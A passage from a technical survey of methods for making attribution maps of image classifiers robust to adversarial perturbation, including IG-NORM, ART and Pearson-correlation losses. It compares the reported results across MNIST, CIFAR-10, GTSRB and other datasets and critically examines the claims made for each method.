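Flattening the loss does help somewhat. Zifan Wang, Haofan Wang and colleagues point out in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) that two input gradients in the same neighbourhood can differ by at most twice the largest gradient norm there, so if all the gradients are small, the differences between them are too. But this limits only the absolute change. Halving every entry in two maps halves the distance between them but doesn't change their top-k intersection or Kendall's tau. A network can also flatten its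 loss by becoming very confident throughout the neighbourhood, even if the gradients of its class scores still vary.

Wang and Kong (2022) make a related criticism of the 1-norm in *Exploiting the Relationship Between Kendall's Rank Correlation and Cosine Similarity*. They show three perturbed maps that are equally far from the original in 1-norm but have very different values of Kendall's tau. The earlier example of four features with scores of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 shows why. Swapping the first two scores changes the map by 0.2 in 1-norm and lowers tau to 0.67. Raising the top score from 0.4 to 0.6 also changes the map by 0.2, but tau stays at 1. A loss based on the 1-norm penalizes both changes equally, although only the swap affects the ranking.

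IG-NORM is even further removed from the tests, because it penalizes the map from $x$ to $x'$, while users normally see maps that start from a black image. Completeness forces the difference between two such maps to have the same total as the map from $x$ to $x'$, but the individual entries can differ. For example, with $f=x_1x_2$ and a baseline of zero, the map is $(0.5,0.5)$ at the input $(1,1)$ and $(0.6,0.6)$ at $(1,1.2)$, so each entry changes by 0.1. The map from the first input to the second is $(0,0.2)$. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether the penalty stabilizes ordinary IG maps.

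### The experiments on four datasets

Chen and colleagues tested the two losses on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (greyscale images of clothing in the same format as MNIST), GTSRB (colour images of 43 kinds of German traffic sign) and Flower. They used a network with two convolutional layers and one large fully connected layer for the two greyscale datasets, and a small residual network with five blocks for the two colour datasets. On a scale from 0 to 1, the perturbation budget was 0.3 for MNIST, 0.1 for Fashion-MNIST and 8/255 for the colour datasets.

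On each dataset they trained one network in the ordinary way, one with PGD adversarial training, and one with each of the two new losses. Adversarial training had the same budget and number of inner iterations as the new losses, so it is a fair baseline in that respect. They then attacked the IG maps with the top-k form of IFIA, using the training budget and 100 iterations (50 on GTSRB). The results are averages over the test images that each network classified correctly. Higher values mean more stable maps.

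| Dataset | Measure | Ordinary training | PGD adversarial training | IG-NORM | IG-SUM-NORM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Top-100 intersection | 46.61% | 62.56% | 71.36% | 72.45% |
| MNIST | Kendall's tau | 0.1758 | 0.2422 | 0.2841 | 0.3111 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Top-100 intersection | 39.01% | 46.12% | 59.22% | 72.08% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Kendall's tau | 0.4610 | 0.6251 | 0.6171 | 0.6747 |
| GTSRB | Top-100 intersection | 54.16% | 68.85% | 74.81% | 74.04% |
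| GTSRB | Kendall's tau | 0.6790 | 0.7520 | 0.7555 | 0.7684 |
| Flower | Top-1000 intersection | 8.12% | 55.87% | 64.68% | 66.33% |
| Flower | Kendall's tau | 0.4978 | 0.7784 | 0.7591 | 0.7974 |

Both losses lowered natural accuracy by less than six percentage points and beat ordinary training on every other measure. Adversarial training alone achieves much of that improvement. On Flower, it raised the top-1000 intersection from 8% to 56%, and IG-SUM-NORM added 10 points. For Kendall's tau, adversarial training accounts for about half of IG-SUM-NORM's gain on MNIST and for 77% to 94% of it on the other three datasets.

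Chen and colleagues state that their models are "consistently better" than adversarially trained ones in attributional robustness. This is true of IG-SUM-NORM in all eight comparisons, but IG-NORM has a lower Kendall's tau than adversarial training on Fashion-MNIST (0.6171 against 0.6251) and Flower (0.7591 against 0.7784). IG-NORM has a higher top-k intersection on both datasets, so it seems to preserve the set of most important pixels better than the full ranking.

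These two shortfalls are small and may be due to chance. On Flower, the averages cover only about 115 correctly classified images per network, and not necessarily the same ones. But IG-SUM-NORM's advantage in Kendall's tau on Flower is also 0.019, so anyone who dismisses the shortfall as noise should dismiss that gain too. The gains in top-k intersection, from 5 to 26 points, are harder to attribute to chance. One of the reviewers of Chen and colleagues asked whether an improvement of 0.02 in rank correlation would matter in practice to someone reading the maps, and the paper's experiments don't show whether it would. Another reviewer noted that the reported measures were bound to improve given what the training constrains.

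The choice of settings adds uncertainty. Chen and colleagues tried three values for the weight of the penalty and kept the one with the best attributional robustness. For IG-NORM on MNIST, they also trained ten networks that differed only in the number of points used to approximate IG in the outer step, from 10 to 100. Top-100 intersection ranged from 59.70% to 71.36% and Kendall's tau from 0.2210 to 0.2841. The table above shows the best of the ten networks, which used 50 points.

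The network trained with 100 points had the least stable maps of all, scoring below adversarial training on both measures. This is unexpected, because more points give a more accurate approximation, so stability should improve or level off as their number grows. The network trained with 60 points also scored below adversarial training on Kendall's tau, but the other eight beat adversarial training on both measures. The advantage on MNIST is therefore probably real for most runs, but its reported size is that of the best run.

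### Later tests by other groups

*Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* includes a test of IG-NORM on CIFAR-10 using Chen and colleagues' released code. Zifan Wang and colleagues attacked 500 images at four budgets, from 2 to 16, and compared the maps by cosine distance. IG-NORM gave the most stable maps of the methods they trained, ahead of PGD adversarial training and their own method. However, they trained the adversarial baseline against perturbations with a small Euclidean norm, while the attribution attacks had a limit on each pixel. They also noticed that the settings of adversarial training affected its results. IG-NORM's lead might therefore be smaller over a better-matched baseline.

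In 2022, Wang and Kong trained networks with both losses as baselines for their own method. Their networks differed from those of Chen and colleagues, and their attacks ran for 200 iterations. They also included TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalizes differences between the predicted probabilities for the clean and the perturbed image.

| Dataset | Measure | Ordinary training | PGD adversarial training | TRADES | IG-NORM | IG-SUM-NORM |
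|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Top-100 intersection | 32.21% | 34.35% | 36.37% | 36.13% | 41.53% |
| MNIST | Kendall's tau | 0.0955 | 0.1846 | 0.2127 | 0.1562 | 0.2240 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Top-100 intersection | 42.83% | 32.00% | 57.01% | 51.84% | 57.27% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Kendall's tau | 0.1884 | 0.1516 | 0.2582 | 0.3446 | 0.4097 |
| CIFAR-10 | Top-1000 intersection | 46.71% | 72.21% | 78.28% | 74.49% | 78.70% |
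| CIFAR-10 | Kendall's tau | 0.1662 | 0.5578 | 0.6903 | 0.5811 | 0.6901 |

IG-SUM-NORM again beats PGD adversarial training everywhere, which is good support for the original result. IG-NORM is again less reliable, with a higher top-k intersection on MNIST but a lower Kendall's tau. IG-SUM-NORM compares less favourably with TRADES, which matches it almost exactly on CIFAR-10 without computing any attributions during training, though IG-SUM-NORM keeps a clear lead in Kendall's tau on Fashion-MNIST. The large gap between IG-SUM-NORM and PGD adversarial training on Fashion-MNIST is weaker evidence than it seems, because the adversarially trained network did worse there than the ordinary one.

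### The optimization failure

On MNIST, the IG-NORM attribution penalty stayed at 10 to 20, while the classification loss was about 1. The penalty's weight $\lambda$ was 1, so the penalty made up more than 90% of the training objective. Across their experiments, Chen and colleagues put the remaining penalty at tens to hundreds.

If the MNIST figures are values per image, the trained network does poorly on the method's own objective. A network that assigns equal probability to all ten digits for every image has a classification loss of $\log 10\approx2.3$ and a penalty of zero, so its objective would be 2.3, compared with 11 to 21 for the trained network. But a classification loss of 1 per image would be surprisingly high for a network that classifies almost 99% of clean images correctly, so the figures may be totals over a batch of 50 images. The penalty would then be 0.2 to 0.4 per image,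 and the failure would be much milder. In either case, the penalty is 10 to 20 times the classification loss.

The erratic training that Chen and colleagues saw in deeper networks fits both of their explanations, unstable second derivatives and an architecture inherently unsuited to robust attributions. This is because a deeper network has less stable second derivatives and is also a different architecture. One could separate the two explanations by keeping the architecture and changing how training handles the second derivatives, or by keeping the optimizer and changing the type of network. A reviewer asked whether "architecture" meant neural networks in general or only those in the study, and the published paper doesn't clarify this. The ten MNIST runs suggest that the difficulty isn't confined to deep networks, since the results varied widely even with two convolutional layers.

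Zifan Wang and colleagues had similar trouble with IG-NORM on CIFAR-10. It was sensitive to the random initial weights and converged much more slowly than the other methods, so they reported the best of several attempts. Their own method, Smooth Surface Regularization, avoids the inner search. It penalizes the largest eigenvalue of an approximation to the loss's matrix of second derivatives, which limits how much the input gradient can change nearby. For a ReLU network, this approximation has a closed form, the same one that arises from attributing the log-probability. Its largest eigenvalue can be computed from a matrix with only as many rows as there are classes. The closed form ignores the kinks between linear regions. On CIFAR-10, the method's maps were about as stable as those from adversarial training but less stable than IG-NORM's.

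Because of this difficulty, later researchers have mostly looked for other losses. Mehrpanah and colleagues (2026) list Robust Attribution Regularization among the explicit penalties that do not scale easily to large models. They propose training with a large learning rate instead, which tends to lead ordinary gradient descent to networks whose loss is less curved.

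## Aligning the input gradient with the image

The input gradients of adversarially trained networks tend to resemble the images they come from, while those of ordinary networks look more like noise. Singh and colleagues used this observation to develop Attributional Robustness Training (ART), presented at the computer-vision conference ECCV in 2020. ART trains the network so that the gradient of the correct class's score resembles the image. Because an attacker can change the image only slightly, an attribution map that resembles the image should also change only slightly.

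### The bound on gradient change

Write $g(x)$ for the input gradient of the correct class's score. Adding and subtracting the two images gives

$$g(x+\delta)-g(x) = \big[g(x+\delta)-(x+\delta)\big] - \big[g(x)-x\big] + \delta.$$

Each bracket is the difference between a gradient and the image at which the network computes it. By the triangle inequality, the length of the whole is at most the sum of the three lengths. Neither bracket can be longer than the largest gap between gradient and image anywhere within the budget, so

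$$\max_\delta \|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\| \;\le\; 2\max_\delta \|g(x+\delta)-(x+\delta)\| + \epsilon.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the maximum length of $\delta$, measured in the same norm as the other terms. If the budget limits the change to each pixel value but the distances are Euclidean, the last term becomes $\epsilon\sqrt{n}$ for an image with $n$ values. For CIFAR-10, with 3,072 values and a budget of 8/255, this term is 1.74.

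The inequality holds for any differentiable network, and the same derivation works with any target that changes slowly with the input, not just the image. If the target is zero everywhere, it shows that the gradient changes by at most twice its largest norm, which is the argument for flattening the loss discussed under IG-NORM. The bound can be very loose. A linear model with weights $w$ has the same gradient everywhere, so the true change is zero, but the right-hand side is large when $w$ is far from the image.

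### The triplet loss

ART doesn't minimize this bound directly. Its loss uses the cosine distance $d(g,x)$ between a gradient $g$ and the image $x$, which is 0 if the two point in the same direction, 1 if they are orthogonal and 2 if they are opposed. Singh and colleagues put two such distances into a soft-margin triplet loss. A triplet loss pulls an anchor towards a positive example and pushes it away from a negative one. In ART the anchor is the image, the positive example is the gradient $g^y$ of the correct class's score, and the negative example is the gradient $g^{i^*}$ of the highest-scoring wrong class:

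$$L_{attr} = \log\Big(1+\exp\big(-[\,d(g^{i^*},x)-d(g^y,x)\,]\big)\Big).$$

If the correct class's gradient is at a distance of 0.6 from the image and the wrong class's is at 0.9, the loss is $\log(1+e^{-0.3})=0.55$. If the distances are equal, it is $\log 2=0.69$. The margin is soft because the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, instead of stopping at a fixed threshold. The loss reaches its minimum of 0.13 when the correct class's gradient points in the same direction as the image and the wrong class's gradient points in the opposite direction.

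The loss depends only on the gap between the distances. Distances of 1.1 and 1.4 also give 0.55, even though the correct class's gradient then points slightly away from the image. A moderate loss therefore doesn't guarantee that the map a user would see aligns with the image at all.

### The training algorithm

ART uses the inner and outer steps described earlier. The inner step starts from a random perturbation within the budget and moves the image $a$ times in the direction that raises $L_{attr}$, which gives a perturbed image $\tilde{x}$. The outer step updates the weights to reduce $L(\theta,\tilde{x},y)+\lambda L_{attr}(\tilde{x},y)$.

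$L_{attr}$ compares the gradients at $\tilde{x}$ with $\tilde{x}$ itself, so the inner step searches for the point within the perturbation budget where alignment is worst. During training, ART needs only two class gradients per evaluation of $L_{attr}$ and no IG integral.

Singh and colleagues used $\lambda=0.5$, $a=3$ and a softplus parameter of $\beta=50$ in every experiment. Except on the bird photographs described below, the budget was 8/255 and the step size was 1.5/255. Three such steps move a pixel by at most 4.5/255, so a pixel that starts at one edge of the budget can't reach the other, and the final perturbation depends partly on the random start.

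These values performed best in the CIFAR-10 tests described earlier, which varied one parameter at a time. The other datasets use the same values, so their results don't depend on separate tuning.

### Stability of the integrated-gradients maps

ART trains the plain input gradient, but in their main test Singh and colleagues attacked IG maps. They ran the top-k form of IFIA with a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, GTSRB, Flower and SVHN (street photographs of house numbers). They used 50 iterations and compared the top 100 pixels, except on Flower, where they used 100 iterations and compared the top 1,000.

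| Dataset | Training | Top-k intersection | Kendall's tau | Natural accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 40.25% | 0.4917 | 95.26% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 69.00% | 0.7227 | 87.32% |
| CIFAR-10 | ART | 92.90% | 0.9176 | 89.84% |
| SVHN | Ordinary | 60.43% | 0.5650 | 95.66% |
| SVHN | PGD | 39.67% | 0.5556 | 92.84% |
| SVHN | ART | 61.37% | 0.7260 | 95.47% |
| GTSRB | Ordinary | 68.74% | 0.7648 | 99.43% |
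| GTSRB | PGD | 86.13% | 0.8842 | 98.36% |
| GTSRB | ART | 91.96% | 0.8934 | 98.47% |
| Flower | Ordinary | 38.22% | 0.5643 | 93.91% |
| Flower | PGD | 80.84% | 0.8414 | 92.64% |
| Flower | ART | 79.84% | 0.8487 | 93.21% |

On CIFAR-10, ART kept 24 percentage points more of the top 100 pixels than PGD adversarial training and also classified more clean images correctly. It led at all four budgets tested, from 2/255 to 12/255, and its scores varied least from image to image. No other dataset shows a gain of that size on both measures. On Flower, which has a test set of 136 images, PGD training performed about as well as ART, scoring one point higher in top-k intersection and 0.007 lower in Kendall's tau. On SVHN, ART improved the ranking as a whole, but its top-k intersection was less than one point above that of ordinary training. Its 22-point lead over PGD training on SVHN is mostly because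 PGD training did much worse than ordinary training.

Singh and colleagues also report large leads over IG-NORM and IG-SUM-NORM on GTSRB and Flower, but they copied those figures from Chen and colleagues, who had used a much smaller network. The effect of that difference is visible in PGD training, a baseline in both papers, which reached a top-1000 intersection on Flower of 56% in Chen and colleagues' experiments and 81% in Singh and colleagues'. ART leads IG-SUM-NORM on Flower by 14 points, so the change of network and training setup could account for the whole gap.

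The targeted attack of Dombrowski and colleagues was a harder test. Singh and colleagues ran it on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, using the IG map of another randomly chosen image as each target. After the attack, ART's maps had a top-k intersection of 70.64% with the originals and a Kendall's tau of 0.65, compared with 31.81% and 0.36 for PGD training. ART kept its advantage against an attack with a different goal, but both networks lost far more of their top pixels than under IFIA, which is designed to displace those pixels. Either the targeted attack made larger changes to the images, which is possible because its original form sets no fixed limit on their size, or the IFIA scores overstate how stable the maps are.

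### How much the bound explains

Singh and colleagues also trained CIFAR-10 networks with simpler losses in place of the triplet loss. One penalizes the change in the gradient, the left-hand side of the inequality. Another penalizes the Euclidean distance between the gradient and the image, in line with the right-hand side.

| Attribution loss | Top-100 intersection | Kendall's tau | Natural accuracy |
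|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the gradient | 74.78% | 0.7140 | 91.34% |
| Euclidean distance to the image | 68.41% | 0.6975 | 91.66% |
| Cosine distance to the image | 91.25% | 0.8928 | 89.21% |
| Triplet loss, lowest-scoring class as negative | 90.75% | 0.8332 | 89.94% |
| Triplet loss, strongest wrong class as negative (ART) | 92.90% | 0.9176 | 89.84% |

The loss that uses Euclidean distance, as the bound does, did worst, scoring slightly below PGD training on both measures. Replacing Euclidean with cosine distance added 23 points, and the triplet form added fewer than two more. Singh and colleagues attribute the difference to scale. For example, if the image is (0.8, 0.6) and the gradient is (0.008, 0.006), they point in the same direction, but the Euclidean distance between them is 0.99. To bring that distance to zero, training would have to make the class score a hundred times more sensitive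 to the input, which is unrelated to keeping rankings stable.

Cosine distance avoids this problem but no longer limits the quantity in the bound. If the gradient at $x$ is $x$ and the gradient at a nearby $x'$ is $10x'$, the cosine distance between gradient and image is zero at both points, although the gradient has grown tenfold. This hardly matters for top-k intersection and Kendall's tau, since both ignore the scale of a map.

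The argument can be repaired by comparing only directions. Singh and colleagues note that for vectors of length 1 the squared Euclidean distance is twice the cosine distance, so the triangle inequality applies once gradients and images are scaled to that length. The angle between two gradients is then at most the sum of three angles: between the first gradient and its image, between the second gradient and its image, and between the two images. The last is small, at most about 4° for an image with a typical pixel value of 0.5 and a budget of 8/255. The bound is useful only if the other two are also small. At a cosine distance of 0.1, each gradient is 26° from its image, and the gradients can be up to about 55° apart. At 0.6, each is 66° from its image and the limit is 136°, well past orthogonal. The bound rules out orthogonal maps only if the cosine distance stays below about 0.27 throughout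 the budget. Singh and colleagues confirmed that ART raises the cosine similarity between image and gradient on the CIFAR-10 test images, but this is weaker evidence than checking that limit at the worst point around each image.

The ablation therefore supports the cosine loss but does not confirm the explanation for it. It also omits a loss on the cosine distance between the clean and perturbed gradients, which would show whether the image is needed at all. The first row of the table compares those two gradients, but with a measure that a network can reduce by shrinking both.

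In a further experiment, Singh and colleagues chose perturbations that raised the classification loss as well as the attribution loss. Predictions became more robust, but top-k intersection fell from 92.90% to 74.24% and Kendall's tau from 0.92 to 0.78. Both scores were still about five points higher than with PGD training. Most of ART's advantage in stability thus depends on choosing perturbations only to raise the attribution loss.

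### Whether the map only copies the image

A map that reproduced the image would be almost impossible to attack, but it would not show which parts of the image the network used. A network can move towards such maps without changing its decisions by adding the same term, $\tfrac{c}{2}\|x\|^2$, to every class score. This adds $cx$ to every class's gradient, but the predicted probabilities stay the same because they depend only on differences between scores. As $c$ grows, the gradient maps approach copies of the image. With a black baseline, the term also adds $\tfrac{c}{2}x_i^2$ to the IG score of pixel $i$, so IG maps would come to rank pixels by brightness. A ReLU network can only approximate this term, but an approximation would be enough.

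The triplet loss partly discourages the network from aligning both classes' gradients with the image. If the gradients of the correct and the wrong class both approach the image, the difference between their distances to it disappears and the loss returns to 0.69. The plain cosine loss has no such safeguard, yet its top-k intersection is within two points of ART's. A map can therefore score well against an attribution attack and still be uninformative, so other evidence is needed to determine whether ART's maps are informative.

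The best such evidence comes from a test on CUB-200, a dataset of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with a box drawn around each bird. Singh and colleagues trained networks on the species labels alone, with a budget of 2/255, and then fitted a box to each gradient map. A box counted as correct if its overlap with the true box was at least half of the total area the two covered. With a ResNet-50 network, 82.65% of ART's boxes were correct, compared with 66.73% for PGD training and 50.2% for ordinary training. ART got both the species and the box right on 65.22% of images. The best earlier method, which hides the most telling parts of the image during training, had reported 62.29% with a similar network.

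If ART's gradients merely copied the image, they would highlight bright sky and water as strongly as bright feathers, and the boxes would probably be much worse. But a good box doesn't show that the network used everything inside it. Singh and colleagues point out that ordinary networks may identify a bird mainly by a part such as the beak, and they count it as an advantage that ART's maps cover the whole animal. A map that marked only the beak would fail the box test even if the network used nothing else, because the test measures how well a map outlines the object rather than how accurately it shows what the network used.

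The gain was also largely confined to the kind of map that ART trains. When Singh and colleagues instead drew the boxes from class activation maps, which come from the network's last convolutional layer, ART scored 58.87% and ordinary training scored 60.37%. ART led ordinary training by only four points on gradient maps from a second architecture, VGG.

In a smaller test on 849 flower photographs, they counted how often the predicted class was right and the highlighted region also matched a hand-drawn outline by the same overlap rule. With IG maps, this happened for 60% of photographs with ART, 42% with PGD training and 34% with ordinary training. This is weaker evidence against copying, because flowers are often brighter than the leaves around them, so a map that copied the image would tend to highlight them too.

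### The objections of Ivankay and colleagues

Ivankay and colleagues raised several objections to alignment. The first is that its link to robustness holds strictly only where the network is locally linear. This objection applies to the theory connecting alignment with robust predictions, which Singh and colleagues cite as further support, but not to their own bound, which follows from the triangle inequality and doesn't require local linearity.

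They also argue that pixels with a value of zero contribute nothing to the alignment, whatever their gradient. This is true of the dot product $g\cdot x$, but cosine distance also divides by the length of the gradient, which depends on its values at those pixels. For the image (1, 0), a gradient of (1, 0) has a cosine similarity of 1, while a gradient of (1, 1) has 0.71. The loss can therefore push the gradient at a black pixel towards zero, but this push is proportional to the current cosine similarity, so it is very weak when alignment is poor and zero when the gradient is orthogonal to the image.

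A gradient perfectly aligned with the image would give no importance to black pixels, even though the absence of ink can be essential evidence. For example, a handwritten 3 differs from an 8 mainly by the gaps on its left side, where the aligned gradient would be zero.

The target also depends on an arbitrary choice of pixel scale. For the same picture, the target gradient at black pixels is zero if black is 0, negative if pixel values run from −1 to 1, and positive if they start at 0.2. Ivankay and colleagues add that the target gradient is large at white pixels, where saturation in the network tends to make the actual gradient small.

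Further experiments used the alignment method to train small networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, where much of each image is black, and a ResNet on Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with fewer classes. The attacks again targeted integrated gradients (IG) maps, and each result is the average of three runs.

| Dataset | Measure | Ordinary | PGD | Alignment | Alignment, pixels from −1 to 1 |
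|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Top-50 intersection | 43% | 52% | 52% | 58% |
| MNIST | Kendall's tau | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Top-50 intersection | 43% | 71% | 48% | 50% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Kendall's tau | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Restricted ImageNet | Top-300 intersection | 8% | 81% | 92% | – |
| Restricted ImageNet | Kendall's tau | 0.20 | 0.78 | 0.86 | – |

These results fit the objection raised by Ivankay and colleagues. Alignment was the best method they tested on photographs but a poor one on images with black backgrounds. On those images, their own loss, which is based on the correlation between two maps, kept 76% to 81% of the top pixels. But the greyscale datasets also came with much smaller networks and larger budgets, so the black pixels may not be the only cause. Rescaling the pixels so that every black pixel had a nonzero target changed little,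 except that Kendall's tau fell on Fashion-MNIST and natural accuracy dropped by three to five points. Ivankay and colleagues take this to mean that the new target is as arbitrary as the old one. It could equally mean that zero-valued pixels were not the main difficulty.

The Restricted ImageNet result is also the comparison's independent evidence that alignment works on photographs, because it comes from a retrained ResNet. The alignment figures for CIFAR-10 and GTSRB are Singh and colleagues' own.

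The loss compares each value in the map with the corresponding value in the input, so it also has no obvious form for text or for categories such as occupation, which aren't quantities that a gradient could resemble.

### Later methods with other targets

Later researchers have kept the idea of giving the gradient a target but have mostly replaced the image with something else. Mangla, Singh and Balasubramanian (2020), in *On Saliency Maps and Adversarial Robustness*, use a fixed saliency map to decide how to perturb each training image, and put no loss on the gradient. The map comes from a previously trained network, or from a box or outline drawn by hand around the object. Early in training most pixels move up or down at random, and as training goes on more of them move against the sign or value of the map. With a box, this eventually darkens everything inside and brightens everything outside.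 The method is meant to imitate adversarial training without running an inner search, and Mangla and colleagues measured only whether predictions became more robust.

In *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) use a loss much closer to ART's. They train on clean images only and penalize the cosine distance between the gradient of every class score and a target for that class. In the simplest version, the target is $r_c-x$, which points from the image $x$ towards $r_c$, a representative of class $c$ such as the average of its training images.

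For the correct class, the gradient direction that Ganz and colleagues train toward can be nearly opposite to ART's. If an image has pixel values (0.8, 0.2) and its class average is (0.5, 0.4), ART aims for the image's direction, (0.8, 0.2), while Ganz and colleagues aim for the class average minus the image, (−0.3, 0.2). The cosine similarity between the two is −0.67. Both methods made predictions more robust than ordinary training did, so that benefit can't depend on the gradient resembling the image itself. It is unknown whether the same holds for the stability of attribution maps, because Ganz and colleagues did not attack any maps.

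Their second target has a firmer basis. A diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise, estimates the direction in which an image becomes more probable. Subtracting the estimate for images in general from the estimate for images of one class gives

$$\nabla_x\log p(y\mid x) = \nabla_x\log p(x\mid y)-\nabla_x\log p(x),$$

the gradient that an ideal classifier's log-probability would have. In practice, the diffusion model works on noisy images, so Ganz and colleagues choose a medium noise level and assume that the result also holds for the clean image. Such a target answers the copying objection better than ART's does, since it differs between classes and depends on what distinguishes them. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) supports the choice by noting that robust classifiers already have gradients similar to those of diffusion models.

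*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) uses a harmonization loss that compares the gradient with maps of where people clicked to mark the important parts of an ImageNet photograph. The loss compares them at several resolutions, because clicks aren't accurate to the pixel, and counts only the regions that people marked as more important than average. Images without click maps contribute only to the classification loss. The method aims to make attribution maps agree with people, which would make them more plausible but not necessarily harder to attack.

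*Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) describes the recent method closest to ART. It uses a greyscale copy of the input as the target for the Grad-CAM map, a coarse heat map that weights the activations of a convolutional layer by their gradients. Another term in the loss penalizes the difference between the maps for the clean and perturbed inputs, so the method doesn't rely on the image target alone for stability.

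The paper's experiments partly test what the greyscale target contributes. If the network relied on the highlighted region, removing that region should greatly reduce the predicted probability. By this measure, the full method did better than the same method without the greyscale term on four of eight datasets and worse on the other four. On a second measure, how well the highlighted region alone preserves the prediction, it did better on only two. The paper concludes that the term significantly improves interpretability, but it bases this on the favourable cases. Replacing the greyscale copies with outlines drawn by people raised accuracy on an unfamiliar dataset from 46.59% to 56.80%, which suggests that brightness is a poor guide to where the object is. The evidence that the maps withstand perturbation consists of heat maps for three photographs of dogs.

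*Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) trains a network so that the map of a geometrically transformed image matches the transformed map of the original. If the image shifts left, for example, the highlighted region should shift with it. The reference is the network's own map rather than an external target, so nothing in the loss favours bright pixels over dark ones.

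## Cosine and correlation losses between attribution maps

Singh and colleagues made their maps much more stable by replacing Euclidean distance with cosine distance, but they used both distances to compare a gradient with an image. Other researchers use measures of direction to compare the map of the clean image with the map of its perturbed copy, so training needs no outside target.

### The scaling argument

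Software rescales an attribution map before displaying it, usually so that the scores fill the range from 0 to 255. The viewer sees how large the scores are relative to one another, but not their absolute size. Joo, Jeong and colleagues (2022), in *Towards More Robust Interpretation via Local Gradient Alignment*, show why this is a problem for a loss based on the Euclidean distance between two gradients. Multiplying the parameters of a network's last layer by a positive number $\alpha$ multiplies every class score by $\alpha$, and therefore every input gradient as well:

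$$\|\alpha\nabla S_c(x') - \alpha\nabla S_c(x)\| = \alpha\,\|\nabla S_c(x') - \nabla S_c(x)\|.$$

With $\alpha=0.1$ the distance falls by 90%, but the predicted class and the displayed maps stay exactly as they were.

Suppose an input has two features and a small perturbation changes the gradient from (3, 1) to (1, 3), so that the larger attribution moves from the first feature to the second.

| Network | Gradient at $x$ | Gradient at $x'$ | Euclidean distance | Cosine similarity |
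|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (3, 1) | (1, 3) | 2.83 | 0.60 |
| Last layer multiplied by 0.1 | (0.3, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.3) | 0.28 | 0.60 |
| Gradients aligned | (3, 1) | (2.7, 1.3) | 0.42 | 0.99 |

Euclidean distance is smallest for the rescaled network, even though its displayed maps still contradict each other. Only cosine similarity ranks first the aligned network, where the first feature keeps most of the importance.

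Penalties on curvature have a related weakness. Joo and colleagues define a cosine criterion, half the cosine distance between the two gradients, and prove that for a perturbation of small length $\epsilon$

$$\frac{1-\cos\big(\nabla S_c(x'),\nabla S_c(x)\big)}{2} \;\le\; \frac{\epsilon\,\|H\|_F + O(\epsilon^2)}{\|\nabla S_c(x')\|}.$$

$H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, and $\|H\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A curvature penalty lowers the numerator, but if the gradient in the denominator shrinks by the same factor, the bound doesn't improve. Joo and colleagues saw this happen in a two-layer network trained on artificial data with an extra loss term that favours less confident predictions. The distance between two neighbouring gradients shrank, but their cosine similarity was very low.

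The classification loss limits how far a network can exploit this shortcut. If the correct class leads the only other class by 4 points, the cross-entropy loss is 0.02. Dividing all the scores by 10 shrinks the gradients, but it also cuts the lead to 0.4 and raises the loss to 0.51. A network with a lead of 20 could halve it with almost no increase in loss. The shortcut is therefore most useful to a very confident network, and only experiments can show how much it weakens a Euclidean penalty.

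### Pearson correlation as the loss

Ivankay and colleagues wrote down the general objective for attributional robustness in 2020 and then filled it in with IG maps, a black baseline and Pearson's correlation coefficient. To compute the coefficient $\rho$, subtract from each map its own mean score and take the cosine similarity of the results. The dissimilarity is

$$D = \frac{1-\rho\big(\mathrm{IG}(x),\,\mathrm{IG}(x')\big)}{2},$$

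which is 0 for perfectly correlated maps, 0.5 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones. It doesn't change if training multiplies a whole map by a positive number or adds a constant to every score.

Adversarial attributional training (AAT) adds $\lambda$ times the worst-case $D$ to the classification loss on the clean image, while AdvAAT chooses the perturbation that maximizes the combined loss. AAT therefore does not directly train the predictions to resist attacks, and PGD attacks reduced its accuracy to almost zero on four of the five datasets.

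The published pseudocode starts the inner step at the clean image, where the gradient of $D$ is zero, so AAT's search would never move. The listed settings include three restarts, which would be pointless without random starting points, so the actual code probably adds noise first. AdvAAT doesn't have this problem, because the classification loss gives its search a direction.

The general objective also covers ART, but only awkwardly. Ivankay and colleagues define the "map" as each pixel's contribution to the cosine similarity between the image and the correct class's gradient, minus its contribution to the similarity between the image and the strongest wrong class's gradient. They set the target map to zero and use $D=\log(1+e^{-s})$, where $s$ is the sum of the map's entries. This reproduces the triplet loss, but $D$ is 0.69 when the map equals its target and falls as $s$ rises above zero,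 so it no longer measures dissimilarity. The objective also allows a more practical target, a map drawn by an expert, but Ivankay and colleagues tested only the network's own clean maps as targets. Since the loss compares maps only with maps, it also suits inputs such as text.

They trained small convolutional networks on the two greyscale datasets and ResNets on the others, starting each from an ordinarily trained network. The table gives averages over three runs, using IFIA attacks on IG maps.

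| Dataset | Measure | PGD training | AAT | AdvAAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Top-50 intersection | 52% | 76% | 77% |
| MNIST | Kendall's tau | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Top-50 intersection | 71% | 80% | 81% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Kendall's tau | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| CIFAR-10 | Top-100 intersection | 66% | 86% | 90% |
| CIFAR-10 | Kendall's tau | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| GTSRB | Top-100 intersection | 72% | 75% | 84% |
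| GTSRB | Kendall's tau | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Restricted ImageNet | Top-300 intersection | 81% | 91% | 90% |
| Restricted ImageNet | Kendall's tau | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

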